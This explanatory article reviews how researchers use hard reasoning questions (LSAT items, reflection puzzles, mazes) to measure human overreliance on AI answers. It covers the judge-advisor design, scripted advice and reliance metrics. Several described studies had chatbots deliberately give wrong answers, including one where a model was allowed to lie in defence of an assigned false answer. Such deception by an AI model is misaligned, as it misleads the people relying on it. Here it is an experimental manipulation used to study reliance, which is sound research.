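# How hard reasoning questions are used to study human reliance on AI answers

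## What it means to rely on an AI's answer

People rely on an AI's answer when they let it determine or change their own. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study when people do this and whether they do it when they should. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people answer test questions and see an AI's answer to each one. The experimenters know the correct answers, so they can tell when the AI helped and when it did harm.

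In one possible trial, a participant reads a short argument and must say which of five statements, A to E, it depends on. She picks B. A chatbot then answers D, with a paragraph of reasoning. She can keep B or switch to D, and only her final choice counts towards her score.

A person who changes her answer because of what a chatbot wrote has relied on it. Reliance is the behaviour of letting an AI's answer determine or change one's own. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, stress that it can be observed directly because it is a behaviour, whereas a feeling cannot. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose, and much later work uses their definition. For someone facing a test question, trust is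 the belief that the chatbot's answer is likely to be right, or at least helpful.

Whether she ought to have switched depends on the correct answer, which she does not know.

| Correct option | She keeps B | She switches to D |
|---|---|---|
| D | Underreliance: she rejects advice that would have helped | Appropriate reliance: she follows advice that helps |
| B | Appropriate reliance: she keeps her own correct answer | Overreliance: she gives up a correct answer for a wrong one |
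| A, C or E | No mistake about the advice, though her answer is still wrong | Overreliance: she follows wrong advice and gains nothing |

The top two rows hold the four outcomes that Schemmer and colleagues distinguish. In their own experiment, people judged whether a hotel review was genuine or fake. With only two options, exactly one of person and AI is right when they disagree, but with five options both can be wrong. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines overreliance as accepting a language model's incorrect recommendations. It also cites a stricter definition, which requires that the person could have chosen better alone. A participant who switches from B to the AI's D when the answer is C has overrelied on the first definition but not on the second, because her own answer was already wrong.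 The broader definition seems better for hard questions, where many people start from a wrong answer. An experimenter who scored only right and wrong would miss her switch, because both of her answers were wrong.

She might also read the case for D, find it unconvincing, look at the question again and settle on C. If C is correct, the chatbot has helped her even though she didn't adopt its answer. Schemmer and colleagues count such cases as collaboration and leave them out of their measure of reliance.

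Researchers have not settled on one set of labels, so "overreliance" can mean different things in different papers. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used a simpler scheme, which leaves out the person's first answer. Under that scheme, anyone who ends on a wrong answer after wrong advice has overrelied, even if they had chosen the same wrong answer before seeing the advice. Another ten used the scheme of Schemmer and colleagues, which does not count that case as overreliance.

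A deeper objection is to using the answer key at all. The participant has to decide before she can know whether D is correct, and a sensible decision can turn out badly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. On this account, people overrely when they follow the AI more often than that decision-maker would. Overreliance then depends on how often a person follows advice, so a single switch from B to D cannot establish it. The labels in the table describe how a trial came out, not whether the participant reasoned badly.

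### Trust without reliance, and reliance without trust

According to Lee and See, trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. It is easy to construct cases where someone relies on a source they don't trust, or trusts a source but doesn't rely on it.

Suppose the participant had no idea how to solve the question and guessed B, which has a one in five chance of being right. She also thinks poorly of chatbots and gives this one's answer a two in five chance of being right. She should still switch to the chatbot's answer, and if she does, she relies on an answer she believes is probably wrong. Schemmer and colleagues give an everyday example, in which a bank customer does not trust the advisor but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

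Now suppose she uses the chatbot every day and thinks highly of it. She reads its paragraph in favour of D, notices that it treats "some" as if it meant "all", and keeps B. She may trust the chatbot as much as before, but she has not relied on it for this question. Lee and See mention that operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it may still lack the time to engage it, or may find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Self-confidence also matters, since someone who is certain of B can reject D without having a low opinion of the chatbot.

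Reliance is hard to identify when the person and the AI agree. If she had picked D at the start and the chatbot had then also answered D, she would almost certainly have stayed with D, and nobody could say whether she had relied on the chatbot or on herself. Guo and colleagues hold that a level of reliance cannot be defined when the person and the AI give the same recommendation, and Schemmer and colleagues exclude such trials for much the same reason. The chatbot's answer may still have affected her. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, cites earlier evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. Perhaps she was about to check her work and didn't bother once the chatbot agreed, but her recorded answer would be D either way.

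Questionnaires are therefore a poor substitute for watching what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' ratings of how inclined they were to rely on an AI system with how often they followed its advice. The two were correlated (0.425), but the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Such ratings measure a participant's attitude better than they predict what she will do when the chatbot's answer differs from hers.

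### The judge-advisor design

An experimenter needs to know a participant's first answer to observe a switch, so the participant answers twice. This procedure comes from research on how people take advice from one another. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced it as the "judge-advisor system" in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, where the "judge" is the person who makes the decision.

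Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, traces the motive for the judge-advisor design to a gap between two bodies of research. Psychologists who studied group decisions mostly looked at groups of equals, while those who studied individual decisions left other people out. Neither approach fits a patient consulting a doctor, because both people contribute but only the patient decides. The judge-advisor design separates these two roles and lets only the advice pass between them. The judge forms an opinion alone, receives the advisor's opinion, and then gives a final answer, which may be unchanged.

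The design spread widely. *Advice taking and decision-making* (Bonaccio and Dalal, 2006) reviews the early work, and *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 articles published between 2006 and 2020. In the typical laboratory study they describe, people answer quantitative or multiple-choice questions, see an anonymous stranger's opinion whether or not they want it, and then revise their answers. If the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. If the answer is a choice among five options, researchers can't measure partial movement, only which option the person ends on.

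The first answer lets an experimenter distinguish between two people who both end with the wrong answer, D. One first chose B, which was correct, but switched to D because of the chatbot's advice. The other would have chosen D anyway. Schemmer and colleagues think the difference matters ethically as well as statistically, because the AI led only the first person into an error.

Experiments that ask for an answer both before and after the AI's advice make people commit to an answer before they see any advice, whereas someone at home can ask a chatbot before thinking about the question. Some experimenters show the AI's answer from the start, which is closer to that situation, but then they can't observe whether people change their answers. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for an answer before and after the advice. Only four showed the advice from the start,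 and some of those used both designs.

### From human advisors to chatbots

Treffenstädt notes that the advisor in many of these experiments was only a series of computer-generated numbers, or advice that the researchers had saved from an earlier experiment. Sniezek and her colleagues objected in 2004 that an absent advisor can neither react to the judge nor try to influence the judge. But the setup also made it easy to study advice from a machine, because researchers could keep the procedure and change the label on the screen.

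Meanwhile, engineers and psychologists who studied automation had become interested in reliance because of accidents. Lee and See recount how pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320, and how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course until they ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Automation researchers call the first two failures misuse and the third disuse, which are close precursors of overreliance and underreliance. Their emphasis on excessive trust differed from that of the advice literature, where one of the most robust findings was that judges give too little weight to other people's opinions.

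Researchers then studied reliance on algorithms that produce a forecast or a label. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate statistical algorithm. The tendency was strongest after people had watched the algorithm perform, because they lost confidence in it faster than in a human who made the same mistake. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) described an opposite pattern, algorithm appreciation, in which people give advice more weight when they believe it comes from an algorithm rather than a person.

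Algorithm aversion and appreciation describe how people treat an algorithm's advice compared with advice from another source, while underreliance and overreliance describe how much people relied on advice compared with how much would have helped. Someone who dislikes algorithms has not underrelied if they reject a wrong answer from one, and someone who prefers an algorithm's advice to a stranger's may still underrely by giving it less weight than it deserves.

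In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, the advice from such a system was a verdict with no written argument. Each of 200 participants judged whether 16 reviews were fake or genuine. After each judgement, they saw a classifier's verdict and could revise their answer. Half of them saw only the verdict, and the other half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that a language model's output can be partly correct, that its confident prose can pass for expertise, and that its ability to answer questions on almost anything may lead people to assume it is equally good at all of them. They also use a wider definition of overreliance, which includes giving the system a task that one should not have given it. Even the narrower definition is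 hard to apply to open-ended work. Liu and colleagues had 77 people use a chatbot to solve quizzes, summarise an article and plan a trip. They planted plausible errors in the chatbot's responses and then looked for those errors in the participants' work. A trip plan can contain some of the planted errors and not others, so reliance on the chatbot becomes a matter of degree.

The five-option question avoids most of that trouble, which is one reason researchers like it. The chatbot's explanation can be long, but its answer is a single letter, and so is the participant's. The experimenter can also decide in advance whether the chatbot's answer will be correct.

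What such a trial can establish depends on three further questions. The first is how difficulty affects reliance. A harder question gives the participant less reason to stand by B and so more reason to take the chatbot's answer, but it may also leave her less able to spot a flaw in the case for D. The second is whether she would treat the same chatbot differently if the question were equally hard but about medicine, or about right and wrong. The third is whether results from one test apply to other situations. People who often follow a chatbot's wrong answers on law-school admission questions may or may not do the same on a puzzle with a tempting wrong answer, or at home when they ask about a rash and there is no answer key.

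## Why researchers use hard reasoning questions

Easy questions reveal almost nothing about how much people rely on AI answers. If an experimenter asked people for the capital of France before showing them a chatbot's answer, nearly everyone would say Paris and keep that answer, whether the chatbot answered Paris or Los Angeles. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used this question only to catch participants who weren't paying attention.

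A question can also be too obscure. Most people don't know which element has atomic number 72 and have no way to judge a chatbot's answer of hafnium, so they can only guess or defer. Deferring may show how much they trust chatbots in general, but not whether they can tell a good answer from a bad one. Hard reasoning questions fall between these extremes. People can make some progress on them but often get them wrong, and they have some basis for judging the AI's answer.

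### Choosing the questions

For their experiment with 400 participants, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, needed questions that were accessible to people without special knowledge, difficult enough to demand real effort, and hard to answer with outside help such as a search engine. They tried multiple-choice questions from several fields and found that logical reasoning questions best combined difficulty with accessibility. They chose two from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which American law schools use to select students. Both were labelled "difficult", and the researchers reworded one so that a web search would not turn up the answer.

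Bo and colleagues excluded fact questions because people can't reason their way to a fact they don't know. They rejected MMLU, a large set of exam questions that AI developers use to compare models, for the same reason. They acknowledge a drawback, which is that the questions people really ask chatbots often depend on knowledge. An experiment with fact questions could still measure how often people change their answers, but this study was testing ways to help people judge an AI's advice, so it needed questions whose answers people could judge by reasoning.

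They used the same criteria to choose a second task, in which participants estimated the number of beans in a photographed jar. This takes no special knowledge, few people get close, and no website has the answer because the experimenters took the photographs themselves. The answer is a number, so they could calculate the weight of advice. However, the effect of the advice depends on a person's first guess. For a jar of 856 jellybeans, advice of 600 would help someone who had guessed 300 but mislead someone who had guessed 800. Bo and colleagues therefore prepared five levels of advice, from very low to very high.

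Other researchers have looked for different qualities in their questions. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues discussed questions with an advisor for up to five minutes, so the questions had to give them plenty to talk about. The questions also had to be difficult enough that people often got them wrong and felt unsure of their answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, chose questions with a particular wrong answer that comes quickly to mind, and their chatbot gave that answer whenever they wanted it to be wrong.

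### The main types of question

In LSAT logical reasoning, the test-taker reads a short argument and answers a question about how it works. Here is an invented example: "No one who had read the safety manual would have left the valve open. Petra left it open, so she is not a trained engineer." The test-taker must then choose the statement that, if true, would make the conclusion follow.

- A. Everyone who has read the manual is a trained engineer.
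- B. Every trained engineer has read the manual.
- C. Petra knew that the valve was open.
- D. Most trained engineers have read the manual.
- E. Anyone who has not read the manual would leave the valve open.

The answer is B. Finding it requires close reading and an understanding of what follows from "every" and "most", but no knowledge of valves or law. A random guess is right 20% of the time. Checking a chatbot's answer is only somewhat easier than finding one's own. There is only one option to test, but if the chatbot answers A, which is B reversed, a careless reader could miss the mistake.

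LogiQA is a collection of logic questions from Chinese civil-service examinations. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25% right. Some questions of this type resemble detective puzzles. For example, one of four colleagues broke the printer. Ann blames Ben, Ben blames Dan, Carl denies doing it, and Dan says that Ben is lying. Only one of them is telling the truth. Ben and Dan contradict each other, so one of them must be the truthful one. Carl's denial is therefore false, and he broke the printer. A person has to keep several possibilities in mind to find this answer, but can check it mechanically by assuming that Carl did it and counting the true statements.

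The Cognitive Reflection Test, which the psychologist Shane Frederick introduced in 2005, has questions like this one: a notebook and a pen cost £2.20 together, and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen, so how much is the pen? Many people think of 20p. But then the notebook would cost £2.20 and the pair £2.40, so the right answer is 10p. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to stop and question an answer that feels obvious. Because the question isn't multiple choice, a random guess is almost never right. Anyone who thinks to check an answer they are given can do so by adding up the prices.

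Many people have already seen the original questions, so Shaw and Nave used seven from a reworded set. One old puzzle appears in several versions. Something doubles in size every day and fills its space on day 10, and the question is when the space was half full. The answer is day 9, though day 5 is tempting. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a version about lilies on a lake, which researchers gave to language models. Jones and colleagues used a version about sourdough starter in a jar and offered only day 5 and day 9 as options, which raises the expected score from guessing to 50% and shows people the tempting answer.

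Half of the 30 questions are about physics. In the hardest of these, a canoe carrying a rock floats in a swimming pool, and someone moves the rock into the water. Does the water level go up or down? It goes down, because the rock makes the canoe displace more water than the rock itself displaces on the bottom. Other questions are about probability, including a variant of a puzzle that Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. One card is red on both sides, one is blue on both sides, and one has a side of each colour. You draw a card and see a red side. Is the chance that the other side is also red 1/2 or 2/3? It is 2/3, because two of the three red sides have red behind them. People's intuitions about objects and chance are often wrong, so an answer to such questions is hard to check, since the correct explanation may seem less plausible than the mistaken one.

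Mazes need no words, and they let an experimenter vary how easy the AI's answer is to check without changing the question. A participant might have to decide which of four exits connects to the entrance. This takes patient visual search, and a random guess has a 25% chance of being right. If the AI answers only "exit C", she has to trace the path herself, which is most of the work of solving the maze. If the AI draws the route, she only has to look for places where it crosses a wall.

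Some factual questions can't be answered by reasoning. For example, people asked which element has atomic number 72 must remember the answer or look it up in a periodic table. If they guess from four options, they have a 25% chance of being right. Reasoning does help with other factual questions. Jones and colleagues asked whether a typical person is more likely to win the US Powerball lottery or to die on a one-mile drive to buy the ticket. Hardly anyone knows the two probabilities, but people can roughly compare them, and 88% correctly chose the drive.

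### How difficult the questions are

Experimenters can measure how hard their questions are by giving them to people who get no advice, a step called norming. Jones and colleagues normed their 30 questions on 90 undergraduates. Accuracy ranged from 19% on the canoe question to 88% on the lottery question, and was between 38% and 58% on half of the questions. The other two experiments took unaided scores from their own participants. Bo and colleagues used participants' first answers, and Shaw and Nave's first study used a separate group that had no chatbot.

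| Experiment | Questions | Chance score | Unaided accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues | 2 LSAT questions, five options | 20% | 36.0% | 20% |
| Shaw and Nave | 7 reflection questions, open answer | about 0% | 45.8% | 46% |
| Jones and colleagues | 30 puzzles and facts, two options | 50% | 47% | −6% |

The raw scores for the last two look alike, but guessing contributes very different amounts to them. The usual correction subtracts the chance score and divides by the difference between a perfect score and the chance score. For the LSAT questions, this gives (36 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20), or 20%. The result estimates the share of people who know the answer, assuming everyone else guesses at random. In the third experiment the result is negative, which is impossible for a share of people, so that assumption must be wrong. Many participants were drawn to the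 wrong answer instead of guessing. On the canoe question, they scored much lower than they would have by tossing a coin. The groups of people also differed, so the table doesn't reliably rank the tests.

Low accuracy is useful because researchers can see reliance only when the person and the AI disagree. Suppose a question has five options and the AI is correct half of the time. If 90 out of 100 people get the question right alone, a correct answer from the AI contradicts only ten of them. If 36 get it right, a correct answer contradicts 64, so the advice could help many more people. A wrong answer contradicts everyone who did not pick the same wrong option. If people's mistakes spread evenly over the four wrong options, the person and the AI disagree in about 54% of trials on the easier question and 74% on the harder one. Bo and colleagues report disagreement in 87.1% of their LSAT trials,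 but their other figures (36% accuracy and correct advice half of the time) would allow at most 82%.

When a question has two options and the AI is correct half of the time, the question's difficulty affects who is wrong when a person and the AI disagree, but not how often they disagree. Correct advice contradicts everyone who was wrong, and wrong advice contradicts everyone who was right, so they disagree 50% of the time on average. On a question that 90% of people get right, nearly all the disagreements would be between a correct person and wrong advice, and the experimenter would see very little underreliance. Jones and colleagues controlled the mix of disagreements directly. In their first experiment, each participant answered all 30 questions, and the experimenters then chose five for discussion: two she had confidently got right, two she had confidently got wrong, and one she was unsure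 about. The chatbot always disagreed with her on the last one.

Participants and a chatbot disagree less often when the chatbot gives a tempting wrong answer. When Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave the tempting answer, it often matched what the participant would have answered alone. Shaw and Nave did not collect participants' initial answers, so they could only compare overall accuracy with that of the group without a chatbot.

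### Why experimenters script the AI's answers

Questions that are hard for people are often easy for current language models. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models an official LSAT from April 2025, which was too recent to have been in their training data. One, Kimi K2 Thinking, answered all 77 questions correctly. On the 50 logical reasoning questions, the six larger models scored between 92% and 100%. The older GPT-4 had scored 163 out of a possible 180 on the LSAT, which put it at the 88th percentile of test-takers.

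If Bo and colleagues had shown participants the answers of a model that is right 98% of the time, it would probably have got both of their LSAT questions right, and nobody would have seen a wrong answer. Even a set of 100 questions would produce only about two errors, most likely on unusually hard questions. If people followed those errors, the experimenter could not tell whether they would also follow wrong advice on an ordinary question. Bo and colleagues kept the mix of good and bad advice constant so that difficulty would not distort the comparison.

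Experimenters therefore decide in advance when the AI will be wrong, which is called scripted advice. Bo and colleagues used GPT-4o to prepare correct and incorrect advice for each question, and randomly selected which version a participant saw. Participants could not ask follow-up questions. Shaw and Nave instead gave participants a working chatbot. It could discuss any topic, but if a participant asked about the current question, hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale.

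Jones and colleagues came closest to an ordinary conversation. They assigned a model a true or false answer to defend and allowed it to lie. They warned participants that the advisor might not always be correct, and gave them the right answers at the end. A live conversation gives the experimenter less control than a fixed text. In one analysis of 677 conversations, the model gave in or never argued for its assigned answer in 16, mostly when that answer was false.

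Scripting also makes the AI much less accurate than the AI that participants know. Bo and colleagues' advice was right only half of the time, on a type of question that the best models now almost always get right. Scripted errors may also differ from natural ones. Jones and colleagues point out that a model may argue more persuasively for an answer it reached itself. An experimenter who wanted natural errors could use a weaker model. Ku also tested two small models trained to imitate a much larger model's reasoning. Both wrote out their reasoning in the larger model's style, but they got only 54% and 46% of the logical reasoning questions right.

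### When participants secretly use AI

Participants can use these models too. Rewording an LSAT question may defeat a search engine, but it won't stop a chatbot from solving it. A participant who secretly consults a chatbot has a second advisor, so her first answer is not really her own. If she then rejects a wrong scripted answer, she seems to have judged it well, when she actually got the right answer from the chatbot.

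The best evidence on how often study participants use AI to answer comes from Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit paid participants. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared ChatGPT histories donated by 408 participants who used it weekly with records of the studies they had completed. About 68% had used ChatGPT for at least one study, but it had contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. 5% of the participants accounted for 64% of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions. About half of the assisted submissions involved knowledge or reasoning.

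The 1% figure excludes other chatbots, which most of these workers also used, and is an average over studies of every kind. Sehgal and colleagues found that ChatGPT use was more likely in studies that paid more and took longer, so it may well be more common in a test with hard questions and a bonus for correct answers.

The choice of platform can greatly affect how many participants appear to use chatbots. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for online work. Based on what participants copied and pasted and what they admitted, the researchers suspected chatbot use by 8% of them on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. They found no sign of AI use in another group of 50 Prolific participants, whom they had asked not to use it. That is encouraging, but at the 8%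 rate they would have expected only four suspected users in a group that size without the request.

Researchers can often detect chatbot use in written answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from online workers reported seeing responses that a chatbot had written. Chatbot use is harder to detect with multiple-choice questions, because a participant can read the chatbot's answer on her phone and click the matching option without pasting any text.

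Shaw and Nave ran their first study in private cubicles on the laboratory's own computers, which makes it harder to use outside help secretly. Online, they could only tell participants not to use it. Bo and colleagues gave the same instruction. Jones and colleagues also asked at the end whether participants had used other sources, and promised that the answer would not affect their pay. They excluded one of 140 people from their first experiment and three of 144 from their second for saying they had. These numbers are probably too low. In Xu and Malkin's survey, nobody on Prolific admitted to using a chatbot, even those whose copying and pasting suggested they had.

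Low scores on supposedly unaided answers are better evidence that most people worked alone. Only 36% of the first answers to Bo and colleagues' LSAT questions were correct. Even if everyone who worked alone had guessed and scored 20%, a chatbot that was right 98% of the time could have supplied only about a fifth of the answers. The chatbots of 2024 were less accurate, so they could have supplied a larger share. If many people secretly used current models, they would score far higher than people usually do, and an experimenter who had measured the usual scores under supervision would notice.

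## How reliance is measured

Experimenters must decide when to show participants the AI's scripted answers and which responses to count as reliance. These decisions can change the result a great deal. For example, Bo and colleagues could have correctly reported, from the same set of estimates, that people relied on the AI in 80% of trials or in 33%.

### Four procedures

The judge-advisor design lets the experimenter see every time a participant changes an answer. Bo and colleagues also used it because they suspected that paid online workers would have little interest in the questions, and that showing the advice straight away would give them even less reason to think, which could make overreliance look artificially high. They paid bonuses for correct answers before the advice as well as after it, so participants had a reason to try the first time. The drawback is that giving a first answer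 may affect the second. A participant who has just chosen B may defend it, or may read the argument for D more critically than she otherwise would.

When the question and the AI's advice appear together, participants can use the advice however they like, including to avoid thinking. A participant who gives the AI's recommended answer, D, may have followed the advice or worked out the answer herself. A comparison group that works without AI can show how much the advice changed the group's answers, but not whether it changed any one person's. Suppose 40% of people answer D when they work alone and 70% do when the AI recommends it. Out of every 100 people, 60 would have chosen another answer on their own, and if the advice drove nobody away from D, it led 30 of those 60 to choose it. The follow rate among people who would have disagreed with the AI is therefore 50%, even though 70% of all participants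 agreed with it.

Experimenters can also let participants choose whether to ask for advice, as Shaw and Nave did with their chatbot. This shows whether people seek help, which the experimenter can't observe when everyone receives advice. However, the people who ask are probably less sure of their answers than the people who don't, so even if they usually follow the advice, the others might not have.

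Finally, a participant can hand the whole question to the AI and accept its answer before seeing it. She has to decide based on her opinion of the AI and her own chances of being right. This shows whether she is willing to delegate, but not whether she would have noticed a mistake. People may be happy to consult an AI but not want it to act for them. In six scenarios in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, participants could choose an AI advisor or decline to use one. They declined significantly more often when the AI would act on their behalf than when it would only give advice on the same task.

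A person can rely on a chatbot in several ways within one conversation. They might ask for a hint, try the question, and then ask the chatbot to finish it. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the judge-advisor design needs a clean separation between the person's contribution and the AI's, which a long exchange doesn't provide. They also ask how to interpret cases where a user accepts a language model's argument but not its recommendation. For open-ended work, they suggest measuring how much a person's draft changes and tracking the model's influence from one turn to the next.

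### Experiments that compared procedures

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Depending on the condition, participants saw its suggestion at once, only after clicking a button, after giving their own answer, or after waiting 30 seconds.

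When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, participants who saw the suggestion immediately chose the same ingredient 64% of the time. The rate was 48% across the three conditions in which the suggestion didn't appear immediately. Because this figure combines all three conditions, it doesn't isolate the effect of having participants answer before seeing the suggestion.

On the questions that the AI got wrong, participants without AI named the right ingredient in 49% of their answers. The share was only 8% when the AI's wrong suggestion was shown from the start, and 27% when participants had to click, wait or answer before seeing it. Yet accuracy over all the questions was almost the same with immediate advice (56%) as with these obstacles (57%), so the obstacles must also have reduced the benefit of correct advice.

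The size of the effect also depends on which part of the decision one counts. Participants had to choose an ingredient to remove and another to replace it. If overreliance means copying both of the AI's choices when it was wrong, the rates were 30% and 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two procedures with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment alongside the X-ray, while the other eight had to record their own diagnoses first. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had answered first. With so few radiologists, this is weak evidence of a difference.

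The radiologists who answered first rarely changed their answers. They revised 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. The AI flagged about 11% of the possible findings, or roughly 1,160 for these eight people, and they reported about 750 of them (65%). They had missed only 47 of those 750 before they saw the flag, so they had found almost all of them on their own. Someone who looked only at their final answers could have credited the AI with all 750.

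Time pressure may affect how much it matters whether people see the AI's advice before or after answering. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), the two groups overrelied about equally when they had plenty of time. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice before answering became faster and overrelied more, although their accuracy stayed similar. A third group saw the advice before answering on some questions and after answering on others. Without time pressure, this group overrelied more on the questions with early advice than people who had early advice on every question. So a participant's response to one procedure can depend on the rest of the experiment.

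*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje et al., 2026) found that delayed, selective AI input reduced overreliance, but participants also disregarded correct advice more often. An experimenter has to measure responses to good and bad advice separately to tell whether people have become more discerning or are just following less advice overall.

### Weight of advice

For answers that are numbers, researchers can measure partial movement with this formula:

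weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If someone guesses that a jar holds 400 beans, sees advice of 600 and changes her guess to 500, her weight of advice is (500 − 400) ÷ (600 − 400), or 0.5. A value of 0 means she kept her guess, and 1 means she adopted the advice. The value is negative if she moved away from the advice and greater than 1 if she went past it.

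The formula does not measure whether moving was wise. If the jar holds 500 beans, moving halfway toward the advice gave her the correct answer, while ignoring the advice or adopting it fully would have left her off by 100.

The weight is also unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice, because the denominator is then tiny. One participant in the experiment by Bo and colleagues guessed 600, saw advice of 544 and changed the estimate to 4,480. That gives a weight of −69.3, enough to distort the average of a whole group. Bo and colleagues left out weights above 5 or below −5 when they analysed the weights. When they counted cases of reliance, they also excluded trials in which the first guess was so close to the advice that the participant would probably have felt the AI agreed with her, as might happen with a guess of 700 and advice of 750. This left 88.8% of the estimation trials.

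Groups that behave very differently can have the same average weight. A mean of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moves halfway towards the advice, or from one in which half the people adopt the advice and the others ignore it. Bo and colleagues found that weights tended to cluster near 0 and 1.

Researchers who want to say how often people relied on the advice must also pick a cut-off. Bo and colleagues tried three:

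| What counts as reliance | Share of trials | Does moving from 400 to 500 on advice of 600 count? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight above 0.01 (almost any movement towards the advice) | 79.7% | Yes |
| Weight above 0.5 (more than halfway) | 60.7% | No |
| Weight above 0.99 (almost complete adoption) | 32.7% | No |

Which of these cut-offs is right depends on what the researcher wants to know. The lowest shows whether the advice had any influence, and the highest shows how often people gave up their own estimate altogether. But a reader who sees only "people relied on the AI in 80% of trials" would probably assume a cut-off closer to the highest.

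### Reliance rates for choices

Suppose an experiment with multiple-choice questions produces 100 disagreements between participants and the AI. The advice is helpful in 50 of them, meaning that following it would improve the answer, and harmful in the other 50.

| | Followed the advice | Kept their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful advice | 35 | 15 |
| Harmful advice | 20 | 30 |

Schemmer and colleagues introduced two rates to describe such results in their 2023 paper. Relative AI reliance is the share of helpful advice that people followed, here 35 ÷ 50, or 0.70. A low value indicates underreliance. Relative self-reliance is the share of harmful advice that they rejected, here 30 ÷ 50, or 0.60. A low value indicates overreliance.

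Bo and colleagues combine the two in an appropriate reliance ratio, which divides the rate of following helpful advice by the rate of following harmful advice. In this example it is 0.70 ÷ 0.40, or 1.75. People who follow helpful and harmful advice at the same rate score 1, whether they follow nearly all of it or hardly any.

The ratio is convenient, but it doesn't show how much people relied on the AI. A group that followed 7% of helpful advice and 4% of harmful advice would also score 1.75, even though it rejected almost all the helpful advice. If nobody follows harmful advice, the ratio has no finite value. It is therefore safer to report both rates alongside the ratio.

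A single follow rate is even less informative. In the example, people followed the advice in 55 of 100 disagreements. If 90 of the disagreements had involved helpful advice and 10 harmful advice, then at the same two rates people would have followed it in 63 + 4 = 67. The follow rate would have risen by 12 points even though people responded to each kind of advice as before.

The rates also depend on whether switching from one wrong answer to another counts as overreliance. Suppose that the participant started with the correct answer in 20 of the 50 harmful cases, and with a different wrong answer from the AI's in the other 30. She switched to the AI's answer in 6 of the 20 and 14 of the 30. Bo and colleagues count all 50 cases, partly because the participant might have learned more by working on the question herself. She kept her own answer in 30 of them, which gives the self-reliance rate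 of 0.60. Schemmer and colleagues count only the 20 cases where she started with the correct answer. She kept it in 14, so the rate is 0.70 and the ratio rises to 2.33. Many people start out wrong on hard questions with five options, so the choice of definition could easily change the results by more than the effect a researcher is trying to detect.

### Which trials and people to count

Some researchers report how often final answers match the AI's, which they call the agreement fraction. Others count only the trials in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's and report how often people switched, as *Adjust for Trust* (2025) does with its switch rate.

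*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports both measures. Participants read short profiles and predicted either whether a person earned more than $50,000 or whether a defendant would reoffend. They then saw a prediction from an AI that was right 70% of the time. When participants had first disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 54% of the time for income but only 33% of the time for reoffending. Their final answers matched the AI's in 86% of the income trials and 80% of the reoffending trials, which on its own would suggest similar reliance on the two tasks. This agreement fraction also counts the trials in which participants had agreed with the AI before seeing its prediction, and those were the majority.

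On hard questions, agreement rates can make people seem drawn to wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw a language model's answer without an explanation or sources agreed with 78.2% of its wrong answers and 67.2% of its right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of people got right in a pilot study, and they warn that the result probably reflects that choice. Suppose 45% of participants would have been right without help. With two options, the other 55% would have chosen the wrong answer on their own. The model's wrong and right answers would then have raised agreement by nearly the same amount, about 23 and 22 points respectively.

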